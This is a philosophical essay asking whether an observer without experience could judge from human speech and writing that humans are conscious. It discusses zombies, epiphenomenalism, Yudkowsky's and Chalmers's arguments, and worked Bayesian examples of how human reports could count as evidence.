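The word "experience" might still have a meaning even if nobody had experiences. Children once understood the word "witch", though they learned it from adults who had never met a real one, because the adults could explain that a witch was someone with magical powers from the devil. But humans who try to explain "experience" soon fall back on examples, such as the taste of a lemon, and trust the listener to see what the examples have in common. If nobody has experiences, it isn't obvious what the word would mean.

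The observer might try to define a term of its own instead of relying on human speakers. Ball describes a version of Mary who has nobody to talk to and introduces the term "Q" for what it is like to be in a certain brain state that she has never been in. Alter doubts that this gives her the relevant concept, since "John's favourite phenomenal quality" might refer to the same quality, and nobody would learn from that phrase what the quality is like. The observer would have a harder time than Mary, because it would need to understand "what it is like" before it could write the definition.

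### Naming whatever makes humans talk

A causal definition avoids that phrase. In *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, asks whether "consciousness" could mean "whatever actually makes humans talk about 'consciousness'". The word would then be guaranteed to name something real. Even if people's belief in consciousness were a confusion, the word would name the cognitive architecture that generated the confusion.

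If consciousness is defined as whatever in humans makes them talk about consciousness, the observer can understand the definition without having felt anything. Human reports are overwhelming evidence of consciousness in this sense, because they are expected if something in humans produces them and have a probability close to zero if nothing does.

However, the observer has learned only that the talk has a cause. A plumber who used "ghost" for whatever makes people in an old house talk about ghosts would soon find one in the hot-water pipes. The observer could trace human talk to some mechanism in the brain, be almost certain that humans are "conscious" in the causal sense, and still think there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it feels like anything to have that mechanism. (To think this, it would need some other way of understanding "feels".)

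Yudkowsky writes that defining a word is only a promise to use it consistently, and that the definition leaves open whether inner awareness is what makes people talk about inner awareness. He believes it is, and uses this as a premise in his argument against zombies. But he says that consciousness does this "among other things", so he treats it as a clue to finding consciousness and not as a full account of what the word means.

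In *Zombie Responses*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky compares "consciousness" with "water". Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. The word "water" refers to H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, even if the speakers know no chemistry. If "consciousness" works in the same way, humans could be talking about a particular brain process without realising it, and the observer could find out which one by tracing the causes of what they say.

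In *Non-causal Talk* (2008), the philosopher Richard Chappell replies that words don't have to refer to what makes people say them. People talk about unicorns and God, but the fact that some part of the brain produces religious talk doesn't show that God exists. Chappell suggests that a word's meaning comes from the ideas speakers associate with it, and that the word refers to whatever fits those ideas, if anything does. Suppose someone has only ever hallucinated fire, and real fires exist but have never affected them. Chappell thinks their word "fire" would still refer to the real fires, not to the part of their brain that causes the hallucinations.

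A commenter on Chappell's post objected that it would be "hideously unlikely" for anyone to hallucinate fire without real fire somewhere in the history of the idea. Chappell answered that an unlikely counterexample is still a counterexample. That is a good answer if the question is what words could possibly refer to. But the observer wants to know how likely humans were to come up with the idea of experience if experience had never existed.

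Chalmers's complaint that functional definitions of experience change the subject applies to the causal definition too. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), he assumes what he calls phenomenal realism, which includes the claim that phenomenal concepts can't be reduced to physical or functional ones. "Whatever makes humans talk about consciousness" is a functional concept, so if phenomenal realism is true, it can't be the concept humans express when they wonder what it is like to be a bat.

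### What a speaker without experience refers to

If humans have no experiences, their mental words might refer to something else, or to nothing. Lloyd's *Twilight of the Zombies* tells a comic story about a man who tries a new brain scanner that can detect experience on himself and finds that he has none. He concludes that he must have meant something different by "pain" all his life, and starts holding up a sign with an asterisk on it whenever he uses a mental term about himself. Lloyd calls his language Zombish. It sounds exactly like English, but its mental terms refer to different things.

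Lloyd then poses a dilemma about whether Zombish can be interpreted consistently, with "experience*" standing for whatever zombies have in place of experience. If it can, every materialist theory of consciousness has an English edition about humans and a Zombish edition about zombies. The two editions have the same words and the same experimental support, and no test can show which language anyone is speaking. The other possibility is that no consistent interpretation exists. For example, suppose a zombie chemist finds a new element and announces it to the press. If discovery requires noticing, and zombies notice nothing, the chemist hasn't discovered the element, but then it is hard to say who has. Lloyd concludes that if puzzles like this one lead to real contradictions, zombies are impossible.

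An observer in a human library therefore couldn't tell from the books alone whether they were in English or Zombish, at least if the only possible authors were conscious humans and zombies in the strict sense.

Chalmers and David Papineau disagree about what Zombish words refer to, a dispute that grew out of an argument over phenomenal concepts. Some physicalists say that experience is a physical process and seems to be something more only because phenomenal concepts are a peculiar way of thinking about it. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, asks whether zombies would have concepts with the same peculiarities. If zombies without such concepts are conceivable, the physical facts don't fully explain the peculiarities. If they aren't conceivable, zombies have such concepts too. But zombies don't know what humans know about experience, so the peculiarities can't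 explain how humans know it.

If Chalmers is right, a designer could give the observer every feature of phenomenal concepts that physics can explain, and it could still fail to grasp what humans grasp about experience.

Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, replies that zombies' concepts would work just as well as human ones. He imagines "silicon zombies", which have silicon parts in place of neurons and so aren't zombies in the strict sense. He grants for the sake of argument that experience requires a carbon-based body, so that they have none. When they call themselves "conscious", Papineau says, they refer to silicon-based properties that they do have, which he calls "schmonscious". Silicon philosophers could correctly point out that humans lack something silicon zombies have. If the outside observer were a creature of this kind and formed its idea of consciousness by looking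 inward, it would be asking whether humans were schmonscious, and the answer would be no even if every human had experiences.

Chalmers allows that something like schmonsciousness may be conceivable, but says that when people imagine zombies, they imagine beings with nothing comparable to know about. He describes two zombies arguing over whether they are conscious in some sense that goes beyond what their brains do, and thinks the zombie who denies it is surely right. The philosopher Kati Balog holds instead that a zombie who claims to be conscious is telling the truth, because its word "conscious" refers to a brain state.

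This disagreement affects whether deference gives the observer a useful hypothesis. Suppose that Balog is right, and that human words would work like zombie words if humans had no experience. The sentence "Humans are conscious" would then be true whether or not humans have experiences, because without them "conscious" would refer to a brain state that humans do have. An observer that meant whatever humans meant could be sure the sentence was true without learning whether anyone felt anything, just as it could with the causal definition. But if Chalmers is right, the sentence is false when nobody has experiences, and the observer can reasonably wonder whether it is true.

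McDermott (2013), in *The Obvious Argument for the Inconceivability of Zombies*, argues that the asterisks mark no real difference. McDermott imagines telling a zombie that its inner life is empty. The zombie asks whether real experiences would make colours more vibrant or Brahms sound more beautiful, and the answer to both questions is no. Its substitute for pain comes in degrees, distracts it, seems to be located in its knee and is something the zombie wants to stop. McDermott concludes that the concept of a zombie is just the concept of a person, and compares anyone who insists that something is missing to someone who thinks dollar bills have an intrinsic value beyond the value people attach to them.

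The comparison with money won't persuade people who believe experience is something extra, because they think they have a reason the dollar-worshipper lacks, namely that they are having experiences now. But the conversation with the zombie fairly represents what would happen if humans tried to explain experience to the observer. Whatever they said experience does, the observer could find a brain process that does it.

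### What the observer can ask

If having the concept of consciousness requires having experience, the observer can't ask whether humans are conscious. It can still ask why humans say what they do, which brain processes are responsible, and whether "Humans are conscious" is a true sentence of English.

If the observer can borrow the concept of consciousness from humans, it can ask whether they are conscious in their own sense of the word. It can give that hypothesis a probability and revise it, although it will need help estimating how probable the reports are if humans are conscious and if they aren't. It will learn about experience from the answer only if "conscious" wouldn't refer to something else in a world where nobody had experience.

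If "consciousness" means whatever makes humans talk about consciousness, the observer hardly needs to ask whether consciousness exists. It can ask what consciousness is, and whether it also occurs in chickens or computers. If the observer can also take the meaning of "experience" from humans, it can ask whether the thing that makes them talk about experience involves experience.

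## If consciousness has no effects, are the reports neutral?

An observer that has learned enough from humans to ask whether they have experiences might still decide that their talk can't help it find the answer, because it can explain every word without mentioning experience. Epiphenomenalists seem to face the same conclusion, since they hold that the way a toothache feels doesn't help cause the complaint about it.

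### The argument for neutrality

When someone with sunburn says "I am in pain", sensory neurons in the burnt skin have set off neurons in the brain, which activate the muscles in the mouth and abdomen that make the sound. *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge* (Strøm-Hansen, 2021) uses this example to support causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The thesis gained support in the nineteenth century, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on zombies, scientists began to think that physics could explain every physical event that had an explanation. T. H. Huxley concluded that humans are "conscious automata" and compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does not help pull the train.

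Closure alone doesn't imply that experience has no effects. Many physicalists accept closure and say that an experience is a brain process, so it has all the effects of that process. An epiphenomenalist has to deny that experiences are brain processes, and also that a cry of pain has two sufficient causes, one physical and one mental, in the way that rain and the sea can both make a swimmer wet. Strøm-Hansen, following the philosopher William Robinson, admits that nobody can rule out a second, mental cause, but finds the idea unattractive because that cause would make no difference to what people do. No scientific theory would therefore need it, and nobody could tell that it was there.

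With these assumptions in place, the argument for neutrality is short:

1. Physical causes are sufficient for everything that humans say.
2. Experience adds no physical effect of its own.
3. So humans with the same brains and no experience would say the same things.
4. So humans are just as likely to talk about experience if they have none as if they have it.

If the last line is true, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Critics of epiphenomenalism use similar reasoning against it, as Robinson, who defends the view, explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999). They object that if the pain doesn't cause the words "I am in terrible pain", the speaker would apparently have said them without the pain, so the testimony is worthless even to the speaker.

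### Same brains and different brains

The third line of the argument compares humans who have the same brains and differ only in whether they have experience. The fourth compares all the ways humans might be conscious with all the ways they might not be, including cases where their brains differ. An observer whose only evidence is human speech and writing may think that conscious creatures are more likely than others to have the kind of brain that produces reports of consciousness. If so, it should expect these reports more from conscious creatures, even though their experiences don't cause the reports.

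The observer can get from the third line to the fourth only if it also assumes that humans are equally likely to be conscious whichever kind of brain they have.

Robinson's barometer example shows why the premise matters. Low air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm that follows, and the barometer has no effect on the storm. If somebody could prevent the storm without changing the air pressure, the barometer would still fall, but a falling barometer would still be evidence of a storm. The third line of the argument likewise removes the experience and leaves the brain unchanged, so the observer can't learn from it how often that brain state and the experience occur together.

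According to epiphenomenalists, the organisation of the human brain produces the reports and may also, by a psychophysical law, produce experience. The experience does not cause the reports, even indirectly, but two effects of one cause can be evidence for each other. Hans Reichenbach held that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once we take that cause into account (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, 2020).

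In *Epiphenomenal qualia*, Jackson (1982) defends epiphenomenalism against the objection that behaviour can't be evidence of other people's experiences unless those experiences cause it, just as a footprint was evidence of Man Friday because feet cause footprints. Jackson replies that if he reads in *The Times* that Spurs won, he has excellent evidence that *The Telegraph* also reported the win, although *The Telegraph* doesn't get its results from *The Times*. Each paper sent its own reporter to the match, so he is reasoning from "one effect back to its cause and out again to another effect". He thinks an epiphenomenalist can reason in the same way from other people's behaviour to their brains, and from their brains to their experiences.

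Jackson concedes that this inference is more dubious than the one about newspapers, but adds that other minds are a problem for everyone, not just epiphenomenalists. For the outside observer, the second half of the inference is the doubtful part. Jackson knows that newspapers print football results, whereas the observer is more like someone who has only ever seen *The Times* and has heard a rumour of a second publication, which might cover football or gardening, or might not exist. This reader can learn from *The Times* that Spurs won, but what they should conclude about the other publication depends on what they already believed about it.

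Humans fill this gap from their own case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for the epiphenomenalist, other people's behaviour is evidence that they are in physical states like those which "in us" produce a mental life. Robinson similarly argues that if other people are built like him, they probably feel pain when pricked. He thinks inferring similar effects from similar causes is safer than inferring similar causes from similar effects, because different causes can have much the same effect. That may be right, but to make this inference the observer would need at least one case in which it knew that a brain had produced an experience.

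### An example with numbers

Let F be a way of organising a brain. For example, a brain with F might keep track of many of its own states and send a summary to the parts that control speech. The observer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that human brains have F. It also thinks the probability that humans would talk about experience as they do is 0.9 if their brains have F, and 0.1 if they don't. When it hears humans talk this way, its probability for F rises to 0.9.

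So far the observer has learned only about brains. Whether this is also evidence about experience depends on how likely the observer thinks experience is with F and without it.

Suppose the observer is indifferent, and gives experience a probability of 0.3 whether or not humans have F. Hearing the talk makes no difference:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.3$$

Now suppose it favours F, and gives experience a probability of 0.5 with F and 0.1 without. Before it hears anything, its probability that humans are conscious is again 0.3, the average of the two. Afterwards it is

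$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.46$$

This observer gives human talk about consciousness a probability of about 0.77 if humans are conscious and 0.39 if they aren't, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.

Finally, suppose it is less likely with F than without F, with the two figures swapped. Its probability also starts at 0.3, but the talk lowers it to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.38.

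Experience has no effects in any of these calculations. The three observers agree about what causes the reports and how strongly the reports indicate F. They disagree only about which brains come with experience, and that is enough to make the same reports neutral, positive or negative evidence.

If T stands for the talk and C for the hypothesis that humans are conscious, the change in the observer's probability is

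$$\Pr(C \mid T) - \Pr(C) = \big[\Pr(F \mid T) - \Pr(F)\big] \times \big[\Pr(C \mid F) - \Pr(C \mid \text{not-}F)\big]$$

The first bracket is how much the talk raises the probability of F, which is 0.4 for all three observers. The second is how much more probable the observer thinks experience is with F than without it. The second bracket is 0 for the indifferent observer, 0.4 for the one that favours F and −0.4 for the one that disfavours it. Multiplying the brackets gives changes of 0, 0.16 and −0.16 in the probability of experience. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives an equivalent formula when retracing a proof by Tomoji Shogenji.

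The proof is about whether evidence carries along a chain, which it often doesn't. A card being a heart is evidence that it is red, and being red is evidence that it is a diamond, but a heart is not a diamond. Shogenji (2003), in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support*, proved that evidence carries along when the middle fact screens off the first from the last, meaning that once you know whether the middle fact is true, the first tells you nothing more about the last. The cards don't meet this condition, because learning that a red card is a heart rules out its being a diamond.

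If epiphenomenalism is true, the talk meets this condition, provided that F covers everything about the brain that matters to experience, because the talk and the experience are then connected only through F. So epiphenomenalism guarantees that the talk is evidence of experience for any observer that thinks F makes experience more likely. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from the argument for neutrality.

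Screening off also explains why some observers can ignore the reports. Suppose the observer that favours F has studied human brains and already knows that they have F. Its probability that humans are conscious is 0.5 both before and after it hears them speak. Similarly, a spectator who saw Spurs win learns nothing more about *The Telegraph* from reading *The Times*. The discovery that humans have F wasn't neutral, though, because it raised the observer's probability from 0.3 to 0.5, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Chalmers's expert in physics is in the same position.

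A rough description of the brain doesn't screen off everything the talk could reveal. Roche repeats Shogenji's example of the Dalai Lama telling you in Hindi that he lives in India. Even if you already knew where he lives, you get evidence that he speaks Hindi. The way humans talk could similarly reveal details of their brains that the description "F" leaves out. Suppose F comes in two equally likely varieties. One is certain to lead to the talk and has a 0.8 probability of experience. The other leads to the talk with probability 0.8 and has a 0.2 probability of experience. The averages for F are the same as before, 0.9 for talk and 0.5 for experience, but now the talk raises the probability of experience from 0.5 to about 0.53 even for an observer that knows about F.

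The philosopher Dwayne Moore doubts that a common cause can connect reports with experience. In an example that Strøm-Hansen discusses, a twig floating down a stream hits a rock and knocks off two grains of sand. The stream forks, and one grain stops against the left bank while the other travels a kilometre down the right branch and catches on a log. The two events have a common cause, but Moore thinks one is completely irrelevant to the other. Strøm-Hansen replies that the grains ended up where they did by chance, whereas a law connects the brain event behind a report with an experience.

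Strøm-Hansen's reply is reasonable if the law exists, but the outside observer doesn't know whether it does. Moore's stream fairly illustrates an indifferent observer's position. The observer finds a grain against a log and infers that something hit the rock, but doesn't know where any other grain went.

Epiphenomenalism alone therefore doesn't make the reports neutral. They are neutral for an observer that already knows everything relevant about the brain, and for one that thinks experience is equally likely with or without F. An observer that has only a library can meet only the second condition.

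### Should the observer be indifferent?

The observer's figures for experience with and without F depend on how probable it finds various psychophysical laws. There are endless possible laws, but four simple ones are enough to reproduce the example.

| Law | Indifferent | Favours F | Disfavours F |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brain has experience | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Every brain has experience | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
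| Only brains with F have experience | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Only brains without F have experience | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Adding the second and third rows gives the probability that a brain with F has experience, and adding the second and fourth gives the probability that a brain without F does. The laws on which all brains or no brains have experience treat both kinds of brain alike, so whether the talk counts for or against consciousness depends only on whether the observer gives more weight to "only with F" or to "only without F". This holds even if the observer is 98% sure that either all brains have experience or none do, and divides only the remaining 2% between the other two laws.

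Since the observer has no instance of experience to go on, it might fall back on simplicity. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, consider which laws would be simplest if experience isn't physical and physical causes are sufficient for behaviour. The simplest arrangement would have no experience at all. If there had to be some, the laws would be simpler if every physical state produced the same experience, such as a buzzing noise. They also cite J. J. C. Smart's 1959 complaint that a dualist's basic laws have an odd "smell", because other basic laws of nature don't single out anything as large and complicated as a pattern of firing neurons.

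An observer that favours simple laws therefore puts most of its weight on those on which no brain has experience or every brain does. This can leave it very doubtful that humans are conscious, but their talk is still relevant. Suppose the observer that favours F shifts weight to the law on which no brain has experience, dividing its weight on each of the other three laws by ten. Its initial probability that humans are conscious drops from 0.3 to 0.03. The talk still raises that probability to 0.046, because its likelihood ratio is about 1.6.

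Simplicity is less help in choosing between "only with F" and "only without F", because the two laws differ only by a negation. The law that only brains that track their own states have experience can be reversed by adding "don't" before "track". Similarly, a formula that makes experience increase with the amount of information a system processes needs only a minus sign to make it decrease instead.

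The observer knows from physics that more of a cause usually produces more of its effect. A larger charge, for example, has a stronger field. The observer might reasonably expect experience to follow the same pattern, and so doubt laws on which experience comes from a lack of processing. This is a modest reason to favour F, but it applies only if experience depends on something that brains with F have more of. Laws based on mass or temperature would apply equally to two brains with the same mass and temperature, however they were organised.

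The observer could try to be indifferent by giving equal probability to every possible law, but the result depends on how it lists the laws. It might list complete brain organisations and assume that exactly one of them produces experience, with each equally likely to be the one. F is then no more likely than any other organisation to produce experience, so the reports are neutral.

The observer might instead list features that a brain could have, such as memory, attention or a record of its own states, and suppose that one of them produces experience. If there are ten equally likely candidates, and brains with F have seven of them while the alternative has four, the probability of experience is 0.7 with F and 0.4 without. The talk then raises the observer's probability of experience from 0.55 to 0.67, because the richer organisation is more likely to include the right feature. A sceptic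 could cancel this advantage by adding absences to the list, such as having no memory. Each list looks even-handed to whoever wrote it, so telling the observer to be indifferent doesn't settle which list to use.

In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid raises the related puzzle of why psychophysical laws match the states of the universe in a way that results in any experience at all. A law could tie experience to an organisation that no creature has ever had. If the observer takes all such laws seriously, it gives nearly all of its weight to laws under which humans feel nothing, whether or not they have F. It still has to divide the little that remains between F and its rivals.

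Evolution doesn't settle the matter either. Jackson compares experience to the weight of a polar bear's coat, which slows the bear down but comes with warmth that is worth having. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we understand why a warm coat has to be heavy but have little idea why a big brain has to come with a mind. An observer that learned that bears have thick, warm coats could work out that the coats are heavy, but it couldn't work out that brains with F have experience. Natural selection can explain why brains with F spread, but that explanation is the same under every psychophysical law.

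### What the literature on harmony adds

If the laws could have been different, it seems lucky that human experiences fit human behaviour so well. People avoid what hurts them, and when they say they are in pain, they usually are. Cutter and Crummett call this fit psychophysical harmony. They point out that other laws could have swapped pleasure and pain, so that people would flinch from enjoyable experiences and willingly inflict painful ones on their families.

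*Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning* (Gómez-Torrente, 2023) describes the different lessons philosophers draw from this. Some, including Chalmers and Adam Pautz, see it as a serious problem for dualism. Hedda Hassel Mørch and Bradford Saad use it to argue that the connection between physical events and experience is necessary. Cutter and Crummett treat it as evidence for God. Gómez-Torrente defends dualism by supposing that all possible worlds exist. If they do, a thinker will find harmony unsurprising, because a conscious mind whose experiences seemed incomplete or unreliable couldn't take part in science or philosophy.

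The outside observer can't use most of this, because each of these arguments starts from the premise that humans have experiences that seem to fit what they do, and the observer doesn't yet know whether humans have any experiences. Gómez-Torrente's reasoning also works only for a conscious mind, since it explains why such a mind should expect its own experiences to seem orderly.

But the observer might already give some weight to one of the explanations. Cutter and Crummett think consciousness and harmony are much less surprising if God or an impersonal tendency directs the universe toward what is valuable. Suppose the observer gives this idea a probability of 0.1 and assumes that, if it is true, brains with F have experience and other brains don't. If the idea is false, the observer gives experience a probability of 0.3 whether or not a brain has F. Suppose also that the idea doesn't affect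 its estimate of whether humans have F. Experience then has a probability of 0.37 with F and 0.27 without. The talk raises the probability that humans are conscious from 0.32 to 0.36, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. To cancel this, the observer would have to give the same probability to a designer who gave experience only to brains without F.

The work on harmony also shows that the observer would learn little even if the reports were evidence of experience. Cutter and Crummett describe two machines that print words and make sounds. The first makes a crunching sound just before it prints "HIGH" and a soft buzz before it prints "LOUD". The second makes a high sound before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD". A common cause inside the first machine would fully explain why its words and sounds go together, but a common cause inside the second wouldn't explain why its words are *true* of its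 sounds.

Suppose humans are like the first machine. Their brains produce talk of toothaches and also produce experiences, but the experiences are nothing like toothaches. An observer that favours F ends with a probability of 0.46 that humans experience something, and that something might be a buzzing noise that never changes. If only a tenth of its weight on laws that give brains with F experience is on laws that make the reports roughly true, the probability that humans have F and feel what they describe is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5%. (Humans might mean the buzzing by "toothache", but they also say that their experiences differ from one another, and that would be false.)

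### Why the observer's starting point matters so much

Scientists often tolerate some arbitrariness in their starting probabilities because they expect evidence to correct it. Evidence won't correct it here if experience has no effects and the psychophysical laws are independent of physics, because every such law is then compatible with the same brains and the same books. Even after the observer learns which brains humans have, nothing it has learned will show which brains have experience.

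Michael Pauen made a similar point in 2006 against epiphenomenalists who do have experiences. They admit that there could be worlds with the same physical laws as ours but no psychophysical laws, so Pauen asks for evidence that we don't live in one. Even if people know what they are feeling now, they need memories to establish a law, and their memories would be the same if the earlier experiences had never happened. Alexander Staudacher replied that this is like asking people to prove that they aren't brains in vats. Epiphenomenalists may not have to answer Pauen's challenge, just as physicists don't have to rule out being brains in vats before they study tables.

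Staudacher's reply is plausible for someone with a headache, who already has one experience to account for. For the outside observer, a world without psychophysical laws is the simplest hypothesis available rather than a far-fetched sceptical possibility, and the observer has never come across anything that would count against it.

The observers that favour and disfavour F both begin with a probability of 0.3 that humans are conscious. After hearing humans talk, the one that favours F rises to 0.46 and the other falls to 0.14. If they then study human brains and confirm that humans have F, they end at 0.5 and 0.1. Shared evidence normally brings reasoners closer together, but it has moved these two further apart, and no further fact about human bodies or behaviour will reconcile them. The analogy with physical causes gives the observer some reason to lean toward F, and the possibility of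 a purpose behind the laws gives it a little more if it takes that possibility seriously, but neither is strong enough to make indifference unreasonable.

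## If consciousness helps to cause the reports

Most people think their experiences affect what they do. If a man yelps after treading on a nail, it seems obvious that the pain helped cause the yelp. It seems nearly as obvious that people write books about consciousness partly because they are conscious. If consciousness does help cause such reports, the outside observer could hope to infer consciousness from them, as it would infer fire from smoke, and would depend less on psychophysical laws that it can't check.

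### Yudkowsky's argument against zombies

In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that people can notice their own awareness causing what they say. He is responding to *The Conscious Mind*, in which Chalmers grants that his zombie twin would write the same chapters about consciousness for the same physical reasons. The explanation of Chalmers's own claims therefore doesn't depend on his being conscious, which Yudkowsky finds incredible. Yudkowsky asks readers to close their eyes and concentrate on their awareness. They will soon think something like "I am aware that I am aware", which they can say aloud. If awareness helps to produce those words, it has effects that other people can hear.

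A day later, in *Zombie Responses*, Yudkowsky set the argument out in numbered steps, which come to roughly this:

1. A zombie world contains every cause of what people say, including whatever makes Yudkowsky say "I think therefore I am".
2. When he attends to his own awareness, his inner narrative soon reports that he is doing so, and he can repeat the report aloud.
3. So it seems that his awareness affects the narrative, and the narrative affects his lips.
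4. If "consciousness" means anything, it refers to this awareness or to whatever makes him say he has it.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are right, a world with all the causes of his words contains consciousness.
6. By definition, a zombie world contains no consciousness.

Yudkowsky concludes that zombies are probably impossible. He says "probably" because step 3, a claim about how people actually work, could be false. Step 2 supports step 3 only modestly, since awareness and the narrative would also occur together if one brain process caused both, as with the barometer and the storm.

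He also supports step 3 with an argument from coincidence. Epiphenomenalists believe that people are conscious, that something other than consciousness makes them talk about it, and that the talk matches the consciousness anyway. The third belief doesn't follow from the first two, so it is an extra assumption, and every extra assumption makes a theory less probable. A theory in which consciousness helps to cause the talk doesn't need this assumption.

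Chappell, who is sympathetic to epiphenomenalism, replied that a natural law guarantees the match between experiences and reports, so it is no more miraculous than the constants of physics. Yudkowsky answered that the law is the extra assumption. Another commenter pointed out that people do try to explain why the constants suit life. If there are many universes with different constants, for example, living things will find themselves in one that permits life. But this wouldn't explain why experiences match reports, because creatures with very odd experiences would still be conscious.

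Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about probability, since needing a special law makes a theory less probable. But Chappell is right that Yudkowsky showed only that the zombie world is strange, not that it is contradictory.

However, the outside observer can't use either part of Yudkowsky's argument as he does. It has no awareness to concentrate on, so for the observer step 2 is just another human report. And there is a coincidence to explain only if the reports are true. Someone who can see only one of two clocks has no agreement between them to explain. Similarly, an observer that thinks humans have no experience believes only that something makes them talk about it.

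The observer can still learn from Yudkowsky that if humans are conscious and describe their consciousness correctly, it probably helps to cause the descriptions. Suppose the observer thinks that if humans are conscious, the probability that consciousness affects what they say is 0.2. Suppose also that humans would describe their experiences correctly with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.01 if it doesn't. Someone who knew that humans were conscious and that their descriptions were correct would raise the 0.2 to about 0.96. The observer can't make this update because it doesn't know that the descriptions are correct.

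Yudkowsky thinks an outsider could do better by tracing causes. He imagines an artificial intelligence that traces the causes of people's use of the word "consciousness" back into the brain. If consciousness is one of those causes, he argues, the system can see that people are talking about something real. The system would find a real process, but it might not be able to tell that the process was an experience.

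### Zombies without epiphenomenalism

Chalmers replied in the comments on *Zombies! Zombies?*. He believes that zombies are logically possible, but he doesn't endorse epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no causal role, and he thought Yudkowsky had argued only against that view. Chalmers holds that if zombies are possible, then epiphenomenalism, interactionism or Russellian monism is true. Interactionism is the theory that experience is non-physical and acts on the brain. Russellian monism starts from the idea that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself. Russellian monists suggest that matter in itself is experience, or something simpler from which experience is built. Refuting epiphenomenalism would not refute the other two theories.

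Yudkowsky answered that zombies are possible if and only if consciousness has no effects that an outsider could detect. A zombie world has to contain all the causes of a neuron's firing. If interactionism is true, some of those causes are experiences, so a world without experience leaves them out. If the neurons fired anyway, the zombies would be writing papers "for literally no reason", which Yudkowsky regards as an incomplete description, not a coherent possibility. He said he was still confused about Russellian monism, but suggested that if we took away what matter is in itself, there might be no matter left to make zombies from.

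They disagree partly because they have different standards for a possible world. For Chalmers, a world is possible if its description contains no contradiction, and it isn't contradictory for a neuron to fire without a cause. But a zombie with neurons like that would make a poor argument against physicalism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, zombies count against physicalism only if they are subject to causal closure, as physicalists believe humans are.

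The outside observer wants to know how probable human talk would be without experience, so it doesn't have to settle whether zombies are possible. Something possible can still be very improbable. Suppose interactionism is true and only experience makes certain neurons fire at the right moments. Without experience, those neurons would have to fire by chance in exactly the order that produces an essay on the redness of red. Human talk would then be very strong evidence of experience, even if zombies were possible.

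Human reports would be much weaker evidence for the observer if Russellian monism were true. Experience or its ingredients would help to cause human speech, but only in the sense that they help to cause everything, including landslides. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said that consciousness wouldn't cause beliefs about consciousness in the way zebras cause beliefs about zebras. What people say depends on how the matter in their brains is arranged. The observer would still have to work out which arrangements come with the kind of experience humans describe, just as it would if epiphenomenalism were true.

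### Does the observer have to be certain?

A contributor to the rationality forum LessWrong who writes as Phlebas agreed with Yudkowsky's conclusion but thought his argument fell short of it. In *Repairing Yudkowsky’s anti-zombie argument* (2011), Phlebas considers a being that knows every physical fact about some region of the universe. On Phlebas's reading of Yudkowsky, this being notices that humans discuss their experiences, judges that they would be extremely unlikely to do so if they had none, and becomes extremely confident that they are conscious. (Scott Alexander later quoted this summary in Astral Codex Ten's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, whose title states the opposite view.)

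Phlebas objects that to show experience is not extra-physical, Yudkowsky would need the being to be certain that humans are conscious, not just extremely confident. The being is already certain of every physical fact. If it is even slightly less certain about experience, its physical knowledge must have left something out, and experience is extra-physical.

Phlebas also doubts that the being could rely on talk in every case. Suppose the only conscious creature in the region is a newborn baby, who appeared there through a freak quantum event. The baby hasn't written any philosophy and may not even have an inner narrative, but Phlebas assumes she has experiences. The being couldn't learn about them from anything she said.

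Phlebas proposes that the being would share the baby's experiences. To predict her brain perfectly, it would have to carry out the same computations as her brain, because an approximate model would make mistakes. Phlebas reasons that if those computations produce experience in the baby, they will also produce it in the being. Phlebas claims only to be extremely confident of this, but thinks the being would be certain.

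One commenter, antigonus, accepted that the being would have experiences when it simulated the baby's brain, but denied that this would make it certain that the baby had them too. The being would also have to know that the same computation produces the same experience in the simulation as in the baby, and it can't deduce this from the physical facts. Another commenter, Tyrrell, suggested that experience might require a non-physical ingredient that the being has and the baby lacks. Phlebas conceded that the being couldn't rule this out, but replied that strange non-physical facts could just as easily undermine its physical knowledge. This reply doesn't answer the objection, because the being's physical knowledge is a premise of the thought experiment, and the question is what follows from it.

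Someone else compared the simulation to predicting the explosion of a hydrogen bomb. A mind could presumably work out what every quark would do without heating up to 10,000 degrees or being crushed by the blast. If experience is like heat, a simulated brain needn't have any experience. But a simulated calculation is still a calculation, and experience may be more like that. Phlebas assumes that experience is like calculation, which the outside observer can't check.

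Another commenter asked about a human with an enhanced brain who perfectly models a rat. The rat associates green with foul-tasting food, while the human associates it with money. Phlebas said the two sets of experiences would occur separately, in different parts of an enormous mind. But then the part that reasons about rats might never find out what the simulated rat felt. It could receive a complete description of the simulation, but that is no more than it already had for the original rat.

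Even if the proposal worked, it wouldn't help an observer with no experience, because the observer would gain experience by simulating a human brain. Oddly, if a perfect simulation always has the experiences of the original, an observer that simulated a human brain and somehow knew that no part of itself had felt anything could conclude that the human felt nothing either.

Vladimir Nesov objected to the whole set-up. He said that knowing where all the atoms are doesn't clear up a confusion, and that more information can't fix a badly posed question. If people's concept of experience is confused, the being needs a better concept of experience rather than more physics.

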